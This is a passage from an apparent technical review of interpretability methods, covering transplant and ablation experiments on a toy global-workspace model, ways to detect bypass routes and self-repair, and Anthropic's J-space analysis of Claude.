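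In most networks, it is hard to know how large such a loss should be. Here it is possible to calculate how well any model could do without the workspace. With every broadcast at zero, the receiver's answer depends only on the question and its own records. The model always chooses the most probable next word, so it must give the same answer to any two inputs that share the question and the receiver's records, even if different people hold the football. Suppose three inputs share both, and the right answers are "room", "room" and "kitchen". The model can get at most two of the three right. In general, its accuracy cannot exceed

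(1/n) × Σ (number of cases with the most common right answer in the group)

where n is the number of cases and each group contains the cases that share a question and the receiver's records. This is the memory-only bound. For comparison with the trained models, He and Wu calculated the score to expect from the best possible predictor with the same information. It was 271 of 512 for one set of questions and 238 for the other, or 53 and 46 per cent.

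The trained models scored between 21 and 27 per cent, about as well as guessing among four places or objects. He and Wu conclude that the models learned to depend on the workspace more than the architecture forced them to. The models' behaviour does show this dependence, but it may simply result from how they were trained. Training never included a composition question without a broadcast, so the models had no reason to learn the best guess from the receiver's memory alone.

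The collapse also occurs when the broadcast is replaced with something other than zeros. In four models with the same architecture but less training, the researchers replaced the broadcast with zeros, an average broadcast, or the broadcast from another input. The undisturbed models answered between 332 and 404 of 512 composition questions correctly, and all three replacements reduced this to between 108 and 140.

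### Three possible answers to one question

The models' dependence on the workspace fits both relay and integration. To distinguish them, He and Wu transplanted a message between two inputs that differ in both kinds of facts. In the input that the model is answering, called the recipient, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the other input, the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers ran the model on the recipient, but replaced one of the holder module's packets with the packet that it had written for the donor. "Where is the football?" now has three possible answers:

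- "room", if the location module ignores the transplanted packet
- "kitchen", if the packet contains the donor's answer and the location module relays it
- "hospital", if the packet names Bill and the location module looks him up in its own records

The last is the hybrid answer, which is wrong for both inputs but would be correct for an input that combined the donor's holders with the recipient's locations.

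An ordinary patch cannot distinguish relay from integration. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting an activation from the first prompt into a run on the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation was sufficient to produce "Paris". But it may have contained either the city or the landmark, which later layers used to look up the city. Similarly, an ordinary donor for the football question would change who holds the ball and leave Bill in the hospital, so the answer would be "hospital" whether it was relayed or recombined.

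The remedy, which other researchers had already used, is to choose inputs for which the competing explanations predict different outputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from arithmetic. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If an experimenter takes the activations that represent the carry in the first sum and replaces only those with the corresponding activations from the second, the model's answer should be 32. The correct answers to the two sums are 42 and 77, so the transplanted activations cannot simply have contained the answer to the second sum.

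Hybrid answers also appear in ordinary language models, but only if the experimenter patches the right layers. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave models a story and a question about it, then patched in activations from a donor run with a different story and question. In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, patching at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the original story, and patching after layer 27 produced the donor's answer. Hybrid answers appeared in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar sequence with stories about people filling containers with drinks. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching layers 34 to 52 changed "coffee" to "beer", which was the answer to neither story. Patching beyond layer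 56 produced "tea", the donor's answer.

The donor's answer may therefore mean only that the experimenter patched a point after the information had been combined. AFGW limits this ambiguity. The researchers replaced the packet that the source wrote in round 2 for the first word of the answer. The receiver reads this packet in round 3, its last retrieval before it answers. No other module can affect the answer after that, so the receiver must have produced any hybrid answer itself.

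He and Wu first checked the test on small networks whose architecture fixes which module computes the answer. In the relay design, the receiver sends an encoded table of its records to the source, which computes the answer. The part that produces the receiver's answer receives only the source's message. In the recombination design, the source sends information about the person and the receiver looks that person up. They trained two networks of each design, and all four answered every question correctly and needed their channel. In 1,024 transplants per network, the relay networks always gave the donor's answer and the recombination networks always gave the hybrid answer.

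Such checks are worthwhile because plausible methods can fail them. The benchmark *MIB* includes a model trained to perform a task through a known set of connections, called a circuit, and scores methods by how well they rank these connections above the others. Patching each connection separately scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking at 0.44, while the best method scored 0.81. The patching run used few examples, which may partly explain its low score, but testing connections separately can also miss their joint effects.

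In the four main AFGW models, the transplant almost always produced the hybrid answer:

| Answer | Undisturbed | After the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's answer ("room") | 2,006 | 15 |
| Donor's answer ("kitchen") | 17 | 20 |
| Hybrid answer ("hospital") | 9 | 1,990 |
| Anything else | 16 | 23 |

The researchers selected the 2,048 cases using the task's rules, without looking at the models' outputs, and included cases that the models had got wrong before the transplant. Replacing a packet with itself changed nothing, and neither did replacing the packet written in round 3, which no module reads. Transplanting only the part of the packet that carries words produced the hybrid answer in 1,741 cases, while transplanting only the summary did so in 41, so the effective part of the message was close to a name.

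If a model answered the donor question wrongly and the transplant relayed that wrong answer, the table would not count the output as "kitchen". He and Wu therefore compared the outputs with the donor runs' actual answers too. In 1,994 cases, the transplant changed the output and the donor run's answer differed from both the original and the hybrid answer. The output after the transplant was the hybrid answer in 1,969 of these cases and matched the donor run's answer in only 12.

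The result is strong evidence of integration, but the architecture made relay difficult. The holder module cannot read the location records, so it cannot work out "kitchen" on its own. Models in which the source could compute the whole answer are a harder test of whether training favours integration.

### How the message changes what the receiver retrieves

The transplanted packet can affect the receiver in two ways. It can change the queries the location module uses in round 3, and therefore which record it retrieves, or it can enter the module's private state directly. He and Wu separated these effects with two interventions. In restoration, they kept the transplanted packet but clamped the receiver's queries to their values in the undisturbed run. In installation, they kept the original broadcast but gave the receiver the queries the transplant had produced. The table shows the number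 of hybrid answers among the 2,048 cases.

| | Original queries | Queries produced by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original broadcast | 9 | 1,990 |
| Transplanted broadcast | 9 | 1,990 |

The transplant changed the output almost entirely through the queries. Restoring the original queries brought back the complete original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installing the transplant's queries reproduced the transplant's complete output in 2,047. Both results held in 2,013 of the 2,015 cases where the transplant had changed the output.

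Together, the two results show that the change in queries was both necessary and sufficient for the change in output. Either intervention alone would have been weaker evidence, because only restoration would succeed if the output depended on the product of the broadcast and the queries, and only installation would succeed if it depended on the larger of the two.

As this explanation predicts, the location module shifted its retrieval from Jeff's record to Bill's, which is required for the hybrid answer. The weight on Bill's record rose from less than 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63, and the weight on Jeff's fell from about 0.7 to less than 0.02. Random changes of the same size to the queries preserved 93 to 97 per cent of the transplant's effect, so restoration did not work merely by disturbing the receiver. The queries also specify a particular person. When the researchers installed queries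 from another donor, in which a third person held the football, the model gave that person's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention.

The output head can read the words that the receiver retrieves, which might have encouraged the models to work this way. He and Wu trained four matching models without that connection. When they transplanted all three of the source's usable packets, these models gave the hybrid answer in 2,021 of 2,048 cases. Restoration and installation, now applied to the queries in rounds 1 to 3, both held in 2,016 of the 2,027 cases that changed. The models therefore still relied on retrieval when the retrieved words had no direct path to the answer.

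This counts as integration because the receiver produces an answer that the message did not contain. It is a simple kind of integration, since the message selects a record and the receiver outputs what the record contains. The receiver does not have to resolve conflicting evidence or combine two partial estimates.

### One packet for three receivers

In the main models, only one module answers each question, so they cannot show whether a broadcast serves several modules at once. To test this, He and Wu trained two models of another version. A source module has data on who holds each object, and three receiver modules have data on people's locations, colours and access rights, respectively. If the source's packet names Bill instead of Jeff, the receivers should look up Bill's location, colour and access rights.

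Transplanting a single packet made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 860 of 1,024 episodes, or 84 per cent, compared with 32 episodes without the transplant. Most of the remaining failures probably reflect the models' ordinary errors, since they gave three right answers in only 874 undisturbed episodes. Transplanting all three of the source's usable packets always produced the same three answers, including any mistakes, that the same model gave when it received the hybrid world as its input.

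The three receivers never all repeated the donor's answers together. Restoration and installation both held for 2,894 of the 2,926 individual answers that the single packet changed, and changing one receiver's queries did not change the other two receivers' answers. So the same message was available to all three, and each used it with its own memory. This version computes the workspace once for each input and stores the results, while the main model recomputes it for every word.

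### Training can produce a relay

To make relay possible, He and Wu trained four models in which the source could read both sets of records for composition questions, so it could work out the answer itself and send it to the receiver. In four others, the receiver could read both sets and answer without the workspace. All eight models still recombined, and each group of four gave the hybrid answer in 1,991 of 2,048 cases.

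The researchers also changed the records in one module but not the other module's copy, much like changing the price of soup only in the price module's list. In the models whose source could read everything, the answer followed the receiver's changed records in 4,578 of 4,650 trials and the source's changed copy in 33.

The first stage of training, which taught modules to look up facts, may have helped the models learn to recombine. To check this, the researchers trained eight more models on composition questions from the beginning. These models also recombined, and their answers followed the receiver's changed memory in 9,253 of 9,300 trials.

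A change in the training data was enough to produce a relay in an experiment by He and Wu. They trained two models with the same architecture from the same starting point, and the source in each could read both sets of records. For one model, they replaced the receiver's records with random ones in every composition question during training, but left the question and the right answer unchanged. This made the receiver's own memory useless, while the source could still work out the answer. The control model trained on intact records. Both models had intact memories in the tests. The table gives the number of cases out of 512 unless otherwise stated.

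| Measure | Relay-trained model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 | 512 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 45 | 121 |
| Donor's answer after the three-answer transplant | 511 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after the three-answer transplant | 0 | 512 |
| Restoration and installation both hold, of changed cases | 0 of 511 | 512 of 512 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary patch (separate cases) | 512 | 512 |

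The relay-trained model and the control use their workspace differently, although accuracy, ablation and an ordinary patch would all have suggested otherwise. The researchers repeated the ordinary patch on the same cases, using donors that allow three different answers. The relay-trained model gave the donor's answer in all 512 cases, and the control gave the hybrid answer in all 512. Changing one module's records confirmed the difference. In 1,171 trials, the relay-trained model followed the source's changed copy 1,168 times and never followed the receiver's changed memory, which the control followed every time.

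This comparison involves one pair of models, but four more suggest that models can become relays with less extreme training. When He and Wu made the receiver's records random in only a quarter of the composition questions, all four models became relays, although two were less consistent. Depending on the model and the set of questions, those two gave the donor's answer in 428 to 482 of 512 cases and the hybrid answer in 17 to 44. The test can therefore also detect a mixture of relay and integration. In many practical systems, a module's own information is sometimes unreliable, so training might well produce relays there too.

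The competition for the workspace made less difference than the training data. Four models that gave each module and the empty option a fixed weight of one fifth answered as accurately as the main models and also recombined. These models could use what they received without learning which packets to favour, although global workspace theory gives competition a central role. The task also put little pressure on capacity, since 640 numbers are ample for a message that only has to identify one of four people.

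### A small model and a site chosen in advance

AFGW is a toy model, a simplified system that keeps only the features needed for a particular theoretical question. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) argues that such models can make a vague theory concrete enough to test for coherence. AFGW makes it possible to test the claim that modules use what the workspace broadcasts, which turned out to be false for the relay-trained models. Albantakis also points out that researchers can validate theories of consciousness only in people who can report their experiences. A small network might therefore meet a theory's criteria without anyone being able to check whether it has any experience.

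The results held in somewhat larger worlds. Without further training, the four main models correctly answered 973 of 1,024 composition questions about worlds with eight people, objects and places, and a transplant produced the hybrid answer equally often. But the records still had the same form, and the questions still required two look-ups. The findings do not establish whether a large model trained on ordinary text would divide its work in the same way.

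To use the three-answer test, an experimenter must also know exactly which facts each module has and find inputs for which the explanations predict different answers. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows how difficult this can be in ordinary language models. The researchers gave models lists of who loves which food or drink, and designed patches to test whether a model finds an item by its position in the list, by the person's name or through a direct pointer to the item. In one example, these explanations predict "jam", "ale" and "pie" respectively. But "pie" was also the donor's answer, so a pointer and a finished answer predicted the same word, and distinguishing them required another experiment. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, many outputs matched none of the three predictions, partly because the signal for position was spread over neighbouring items.

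He and Wu chose the packet and the queries for their main tests before they evaluated the models, so they could not search many sites and report only the one with the strongest effect. But a fixed site can miss content that travels at other times. In models with equal weights for every packet, transplanting one packet produced 1,835 hybrid answers in 2,048 cases, while transplanting three produced 2,001. The difference was larger in two models that used a workspace of slots similar to that of Goyal and colleagues, where one packet produced 235 and 213 hybrid answers in 512 cases and three packets produced 432 and 416. Restoration has the same weakness. In the models without a direct connection from retrieved words to the output head, restoring only the last queries undid 487 of 547 changes, while restoring the queries in all three rounds undid 546. A low rate of hybrid answers at one site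 is therefore weak evidence that the receiver does not use the message.

The memory-only bound depends on the workspace being the only route between modules, which AFGW guarantees by design. The transplant does not require this, and He and Wu also applied it to models with a second route and to the pretrained language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In these models, a low loss from ablation no longer implies that the receiver makes little use of the channel.

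## What the tests show when a second route exists

AFGW's split memories and restricted output head leave no route around its workspace. He and Wu also trained models that have such a route and ran the same tests on them.

### One module that does all the work

The single-reader model has most of AFGW's parts, but one module can read all the records, and the output head can read the workspace directly. The inputs are short stories in which people move around and pick up objects. Half of the questions take two steps, finding who holds an object and then where that person last went. He and Wu trained two such models, and each answered all 4,096 of its test questions correctly.

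They then intervened on 2,048 of these runs. Zeroing the broadcast to the modules changed no output, and neither did replacing it with a broadcast from a run with a different question about the same story. The workspace also has a slot for the question. When they zeroed that too, the modules received nothing from the workspace, but 2,017 of the 2,048 answers were still correct. The reader could carry the result of one look-up into the next in its private state, so nothing had to pass between modules.

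The output head did use the workspace. The network lost 405 correct answers when the workspace was zeroed only where the output head reads it, and 514, a quarter of the total, when it was zeroed everywhere. Removing the whole workspace therefore shows that the network depends on it, but an experimenter might also wrongly conclude that the modules communicate through it. Ablating the workspace separately for each part that reads it avoids this mistake.

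A module may use the workspace even when it could manage without it. This happened in the versions of AFGW whose receiver could read both sets of records. In four of them, which had less training than the main models, zeroing the broadcast reduced the number of correct answers by between 214 and 246 out of 512. The single-reader model differs from these in its task, its output head and its earlier training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made its broadcast redundant.

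### A learned link between the two readers

In a more controlled experiment, He and Wu gave AFGW a bypass. In each round, a learned linear map converted the private state of one of the two modules with a memory into a signal, which the other received in the next round. The link added 98,816 parameters, about 1.4 per cent of the model.

In two models, the bypass started at zero, and training could change it. It stayed unused, and no measure of its use exceeded 5 cases in 512. In two others, the bypass started with ordinary initial weights, and the researchers zeroed the workspace in a random half of the training examples, leaving only the bypass. These models learned to use both routes. The table shows how many of 512 composition questions they answered correctly. All the models in this experiment had the shorter training, so they made many errors even when undisturbed.

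| Intervention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace zeroed | 342 | 357 |
| Bypass zeroed | 363 | 366 |
| Both zeroed | 120 | 147 |
| Workspace content from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Bypass content from another input | 240 | 304 |
| Both from another input | 109 | 124 |

Under zero ablation, these models look as if they follow the max rule. Zeroing the workspace removes 22 correct answers in model A and 6 in model B. Zeroing the bypass removes one in model A and adds three in model B. Zeroing both removes 244 in model A and 216 in model B.

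Resample ablation, which replaces a route's content with content from another input, gave different results from zeroing. It lost 96 and 84 correct answers when applied to the workspace, and 124 and 59 when applied to the bypass. The models had often been trained with an empty workspace and had learned to work without its content, but content from the wrong input still caused errors. Zeroing therefore tested whether the network could work without a route, while resampling tested whether the route's content affected the answer when both routes were open. An experimenter who doesn't know what kinds of damage a network was exposed to in training should try both.

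The three-answer transplant also detected the workspace's influence. Transplanting one packet moved 76 outputs to the hybrid answer in model A and 134 in model B, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. Transplanting all three usable packets moved 158 and 211, and transplanting only the bypass signal over the same rounds moved 171 and 123. The effects of the two routes are nearly additive, and He and Wu put the split between workspace and bypass at 48 to 52 in model A and 64 to 36 in model B.

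Restoration and installation, the two interventions on the receiver's queries, gave the expected results for the workspace transplant in 305 of 309 changed cases. But restoring the receiver's last queries also undid 419 of the 420 changes that the bypass transplant had produced. Both routes affect the answer by changing what the receiver looks up. Restoration therefore shows only where a message acts, not which route it took, although in the original AFGW it seemed to reveal how the broadcast works.

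He and Wu analysed each model twice, once as if they didn't know about the bypass and once with access to it. In the blind analysis, the workspace's content matters, but removing the workspace has little effect. This pattern suggests a second route but doesn't show where it is. The researchers need access to the bypass to disturb both routes together or to measure how much of the effect goes through each.

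The blind analysis can also compare the scores with the memory-only bound, which is the score that the best guess from the receiver's memory would reach on comparable questions. With the workspace zeroed, the models scored 342 and 357, well above their bounds of 271 and 238, so the receiver must have been getting information from somewhere else. With both routes disturbed, the scores fall well below the bound, so they give no evidence of a third route.

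### A written name in Qwen

In an ordinary language model, nobody can list all the routes. He and Wu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, at a point where they knew which activation carried the message. The model first answers a question about who owns something with a name. The user then gives it a table of names and locker codes and asks for that person's code. They replaced the layer 4 activation at the name with the one from a run in which somebody else was the owner. If the model uses the new name to search the original table, it gives the hybrid answer, which is the new owner's code from that table.

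Of 128 cases, the number with hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71, while the number with the donor's own answer rose only from 5 to 11. The attention pattern from the answer position, which determines how much that position reads from each earlier one, is the equivalent here of AFGW's queries. In layers 20 to 27, restoring the original pattern undid the change, and installing only the new pattern reproduced it. Both results held in 70 of the 72 cases where the transplant had changed the output, compared with 2 of 72 for random patterns that differed from the original by the same amount.

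The model also had other ways to find the owner. The researchers averaged what attention reads at the name in every layer, so that later positions could read nothing specific there, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 69 of 128. The model may have gone back to the earlier text about ownership. The same redundancy could explain why the transplant had no effect in 56 cases, although the experiment doesn't establish this. The experiment shows that the transplant can detect integration in a pretrained model even when other routes are open. However, the message was a word that the model had written out, which is much easier to locate than an internal centre.

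### Compensation after ablation

He and Wu trained their models to tolerate the loss of a route, but language models often tolerate such losses without that training. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one did more to raise the probability of the word that the model had been about to produce. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower that word's probability, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so training with disabled parts doesn't explain the effect.

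*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single attention heads in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Possibly 30 per cent of it came from normalisation, the step that divides the sum of all the parts' outputs by its overall size before the model chooses a word. Removing a head often makes the sum smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains and produces this part of the repair without a second route.

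A more recent explanation is that the compensating parts were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict's strength. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the right verdict. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement, a part's contribution was roughly

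E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution without the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 parts the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 parts are counterweights, whose contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a failure would bend the line. The evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at one position.

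The same scale shows why the choice of ablation matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. The halfway value, 3, carries no signal, so λ is 1 at 4, 0 at 3, −1 at 2 and −3 at 0. Zeroing this neuron to remove the signal for "true" therefore inserts a signal for "false" three times as strong as normal.

A counterweight, meaning a later part that cancels some of the centre's effect, can look like a bypass. Suppose the centre adds 1 to the output and a later part subtracts 0.8 of whatever the centre carries. Ablating the centre then lowers the output by only 0.2, even though no information went around it. An experimenter can distinguish the two by keeping the centre disabled and changing the source's information. If the output changes accordingly, there is a bypass, because a counterweight that gets its information only from the centre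 could not respond to the change.

Backups that do carry information are hard to find in an undamaged network. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a perfectly silent backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation and gradient, and zero ablation effect. In that case, no score computed from these three measures can tell them apart. The paper's method first removes the known parts, then ranks every other part by how much its ablation effect has grown.

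They tested it on the name movers in GPT-2 small and their eight known backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups already contributed 0.57 directly before the removal, and this rose to 1.68 afterward. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 when heads were ranked by the best score from the undamaged model. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not compensate, lowered the preference by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

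### Routes that cancel each other

Two routes can also oppose each other. Suppose the output is Y = w − d, and a change of input moves both the centre's signal w and the bypass signal d from 0 to 1. The mediated effect is then 1, the direct effect is −1 and the total effect is 0. Ablating either route reveals the cancellation, but an experimenter who first looks for inputs or parts that affect the output will discard this input before testing any routes.

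Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found such cancellation in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron was active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the network's score for "3". The researchers calculated how much each of the 16,384 paths from that neuron contributed to the score by multiplying the gradients along each path and adding up the products as the image changed gradually from blank to complete. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output. The neuron's positive and negative paths were about as strong as in cases where it had a large effect, but here they nearly cancelled.

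The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so Liu and colleagues also developed a search that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. It worked on a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths. They applied the method mainly to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina. A path's measured contribution depends on the chosen baseline, such as a blank image. In a language model, the method could identify candidate routes to test with interventions.

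### Routes that an intervention creates

An apparent bypass may exist only because of the experiment. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common ways of editing activations, and all three produced values outside the network's normal range. This can be harmless, for instance when the difference does not affect later layers, but it can also activate a part of the network that is otherwise never active.

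Grant and colleagues construct a small example with two classes of input, A and B, and a score that is positive only for A. They add the average difference between the classes to activations from class B, and the score becomes positive, as if the edit had turned B into A. In one of the two B cases, however, the whole score comes from a unit that is off for every natural input of either class. When they move the edited activations back into the natural range of class A, the effect disappears.

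The side effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extension of the example, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 to make the network choose a third class, C. After the edit, a signal above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would not have seen the side effect.

Clamping can have a version of this problem even though it uses only natural values. If the centre still holds "soup" while a bypass carries "steak", the network is processing a combination that may never occur in normal use, and some of the remaining effect could be a response to the contradiction. A change in the output is stronger evidence of a bypass if the output changes specifically to the answer for steak, and if the same pattern holds for many other dishes.

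### A search for an unknown bypass

These results suggest an order in which to work for someone who has identified a centre, a source and a receiver but doesn't know what other routes exist.

1. Work out how well the receiver could do with its own information alone.
2. Disable the centre with zeros, with averages and with content from other inputs. A score clearly above the receiver's own best shows that a bypass exists. A low score doesn't rule one out, since the damage may have disrupted the receiver.
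3. Change only the source's information and see whether the output follows. Do this with the centre clamped, which reveals bypasses in normal use, and with the centre disabled, which can also reveal backups. Repeat the clamp with several different contents.
4. Keep the centre disabled and look for parts whose ablation effect has grown. Then add denoising, as Chen and colleagues recommend, to catch parallel routes that removal misses.
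5. Use path patching to trace the connections from source to receiver through these parts. Include parts with no total effect, since their routes may cancel.
6. Apply the three-answer transplant to each route separately and then to all of them together.
7. Disable the centre and all the routes found so far. If the output still follows the source, return to step 4.

Every intervention needs a control with noise of the same size and a check for parts that are active only during the intervention. In the models with the added link, step 2 would have revealed the bypass (scores of 342 and 357), and step 7 would have ended the search.

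Step 4 is the most likely to fail. If two backups can each replace the centre, then once the centre is removed, each backup can compensate for the loss of the other, so neither one's ablation effect grows. Denoising one part at a time can reveal these backups, but not a route that needs two parts at once. The ranking also depends on removing the right parts first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, a known backup outranked another head with a probability of only 0.40, worse than chance. Across other mechanisms, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

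Interactions between routes can also distort the shares measured in step 6. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that when researchers patch GPT-2 small, parts whose importance depends on other parts go undetected or appear too important. Each remedy the paper considered had its own failures.

The experimenter must also know where the centre ends. In most language models, all parts write to the same running sum of activations, and a copy of the message just outside the chosen boundary will count as a bypass. The procedure will also miss a route that operates only on rare inputs unless the test set includes them, so a search that finds nothing can put an upper limit on the size of a bypass only for inputs like those tested.

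## Claude's J-space: evidence that a small set of representations carries reasoning

The parts of a transformer exchange almost all their information through a running sum called the residual stream. For each token, which is a word or piece of a word, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. Attention heads bring in content from earlier tokens, while MLP blocks process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to score how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

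If the whole stream counted as the centre, there would be hardly any bypasses to find, because information has almost nowhere else to travel. The question is more interesting when the proposed centre is only part of the stream. Suppose the vector at some layer is

h = a·v + b·z

where v and z are perpendicular directions, and a and b are the amounts of each. If the centre consists of v alone, b is a signal on a bypass. It has no separate wire that an experimenter could cut, since both signals are spread over the same numbers. To block one and spare the other, the experimenter has to change a and leave b alone, which works only if v is the right direction.

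In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) proposed a set of such directions in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and called it the J-space. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

The method starts by asking what would happen to the model's words if an activation changed slightly. Let h(ℓ, t) be the vector at layer ℓ and token position t. Adding a small change δ to it shifts the final vector at position t′ by approximately

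[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each number in the final vector to each number in the earlier one. A token can affect only itself and later tokens, so t′ is never earlier than t. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages

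Now let u(w) be the row of the unembedding that produces the score for token w. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, δ changes that score on average by about u(w) J(ℓ) δ. The J-lens vector for w is therefore

v(w) = u(w) J(ℓ)

An activation with a large component along v(w) makes the model more likely to output w, now or later. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, compares an activation with every token's vector and lists the tokens that match best.

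Averaging across texts separates a general disposition to say something from effects specific to one text. Suppose one direction raises the score for "soup" by 1 in every text, while another raises it by 3 in half the texts and lowers it by 3 in the others. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens detects the first direction and misses the second, even though the second has a larger effect in each text. A signal that only changes how later layers handle other content could easily behave like the second direction.

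Some positions contribute far more to the average than others. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of the Jacobians' strength comes from tokens acting on their own position and from a few positions that interact with many others. It treats the rest as noise and proposes leaving it out. Even so, the vectors generally do what the derivation predicts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 language models by adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the network. In 18 of them, at least 92 per cent of the words tested became the model's top candidate when their vectors were added.

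The lens can also show content that the model is not about to output. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of "crookedly". This is evidence of presence, the first of the four claims about a centre.

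### Where the J-space ends

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can generally produce any activation, and in many ways. To pick out a smaller region, Gurnee and colleagues limited how many vectors a combination may contain. The J-space is the set of all points of the form

Σ a(i) v(i), with every a(i) ≥ 0 and at most k terms

k is usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space part is the point in the J-space closest to the activation. A search procedure finds this point approximately, and subtracting it from the activation gives the remainder.

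The remainder can still contain something the lens would detect. It is roughly perpendicular to the few vectors the search selected, but it may overlap with many of the thousands it did not select. The boundary between centre and bypass therefore depends on k and the search, as well as on the model.

### Swapping one unspoken concept for another

To test whether the model uses the content of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. They first measured how much of each of the two J-lens vectors an activation contained. If V is the matrix with the two vectors as columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the two amounts are c = V⁺h. They then replaced the activation with

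h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap, and everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

The best-known example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" at every position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Such two-hop questions require the model to infer something unstated and then use it. On 50 of them, a swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

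Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping in the vector for "ant" changed a step in the reasoning or only relayed an answer, since the vector might already contain some "6". They compared swaps of the unspoken concept with direct swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only by bringing in some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that later layers used "ant" to work out the answer.

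A planning example is harder to explain as relay. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model ended its couplet with "coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned last word had influenced the word before it.

The results are less clear in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews invited by Anthropic, includes one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who repeated several of the experiments on Qwen with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be close to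 the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, so a model could reach "Paris" by addition without first identifying France. In Claude, the difference in depth counts against this explanation. The poetry and arithmetic experiments also failed in Qwen, though Nanda thinks that experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities may explain the failures. Experiments with prompts in several languages did replicate.

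### One concept, many functions

In a workspace, many parts of the network should be able to use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model for different facts about France, such as its capital, main language and continent. When they made the same swap in each case, replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A vector that carried only one finished answer could not have produced all three.

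The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions for each category. The swap made the expected answer the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, 34 of 96 with months and animals combined, and none of the 48 with number words.

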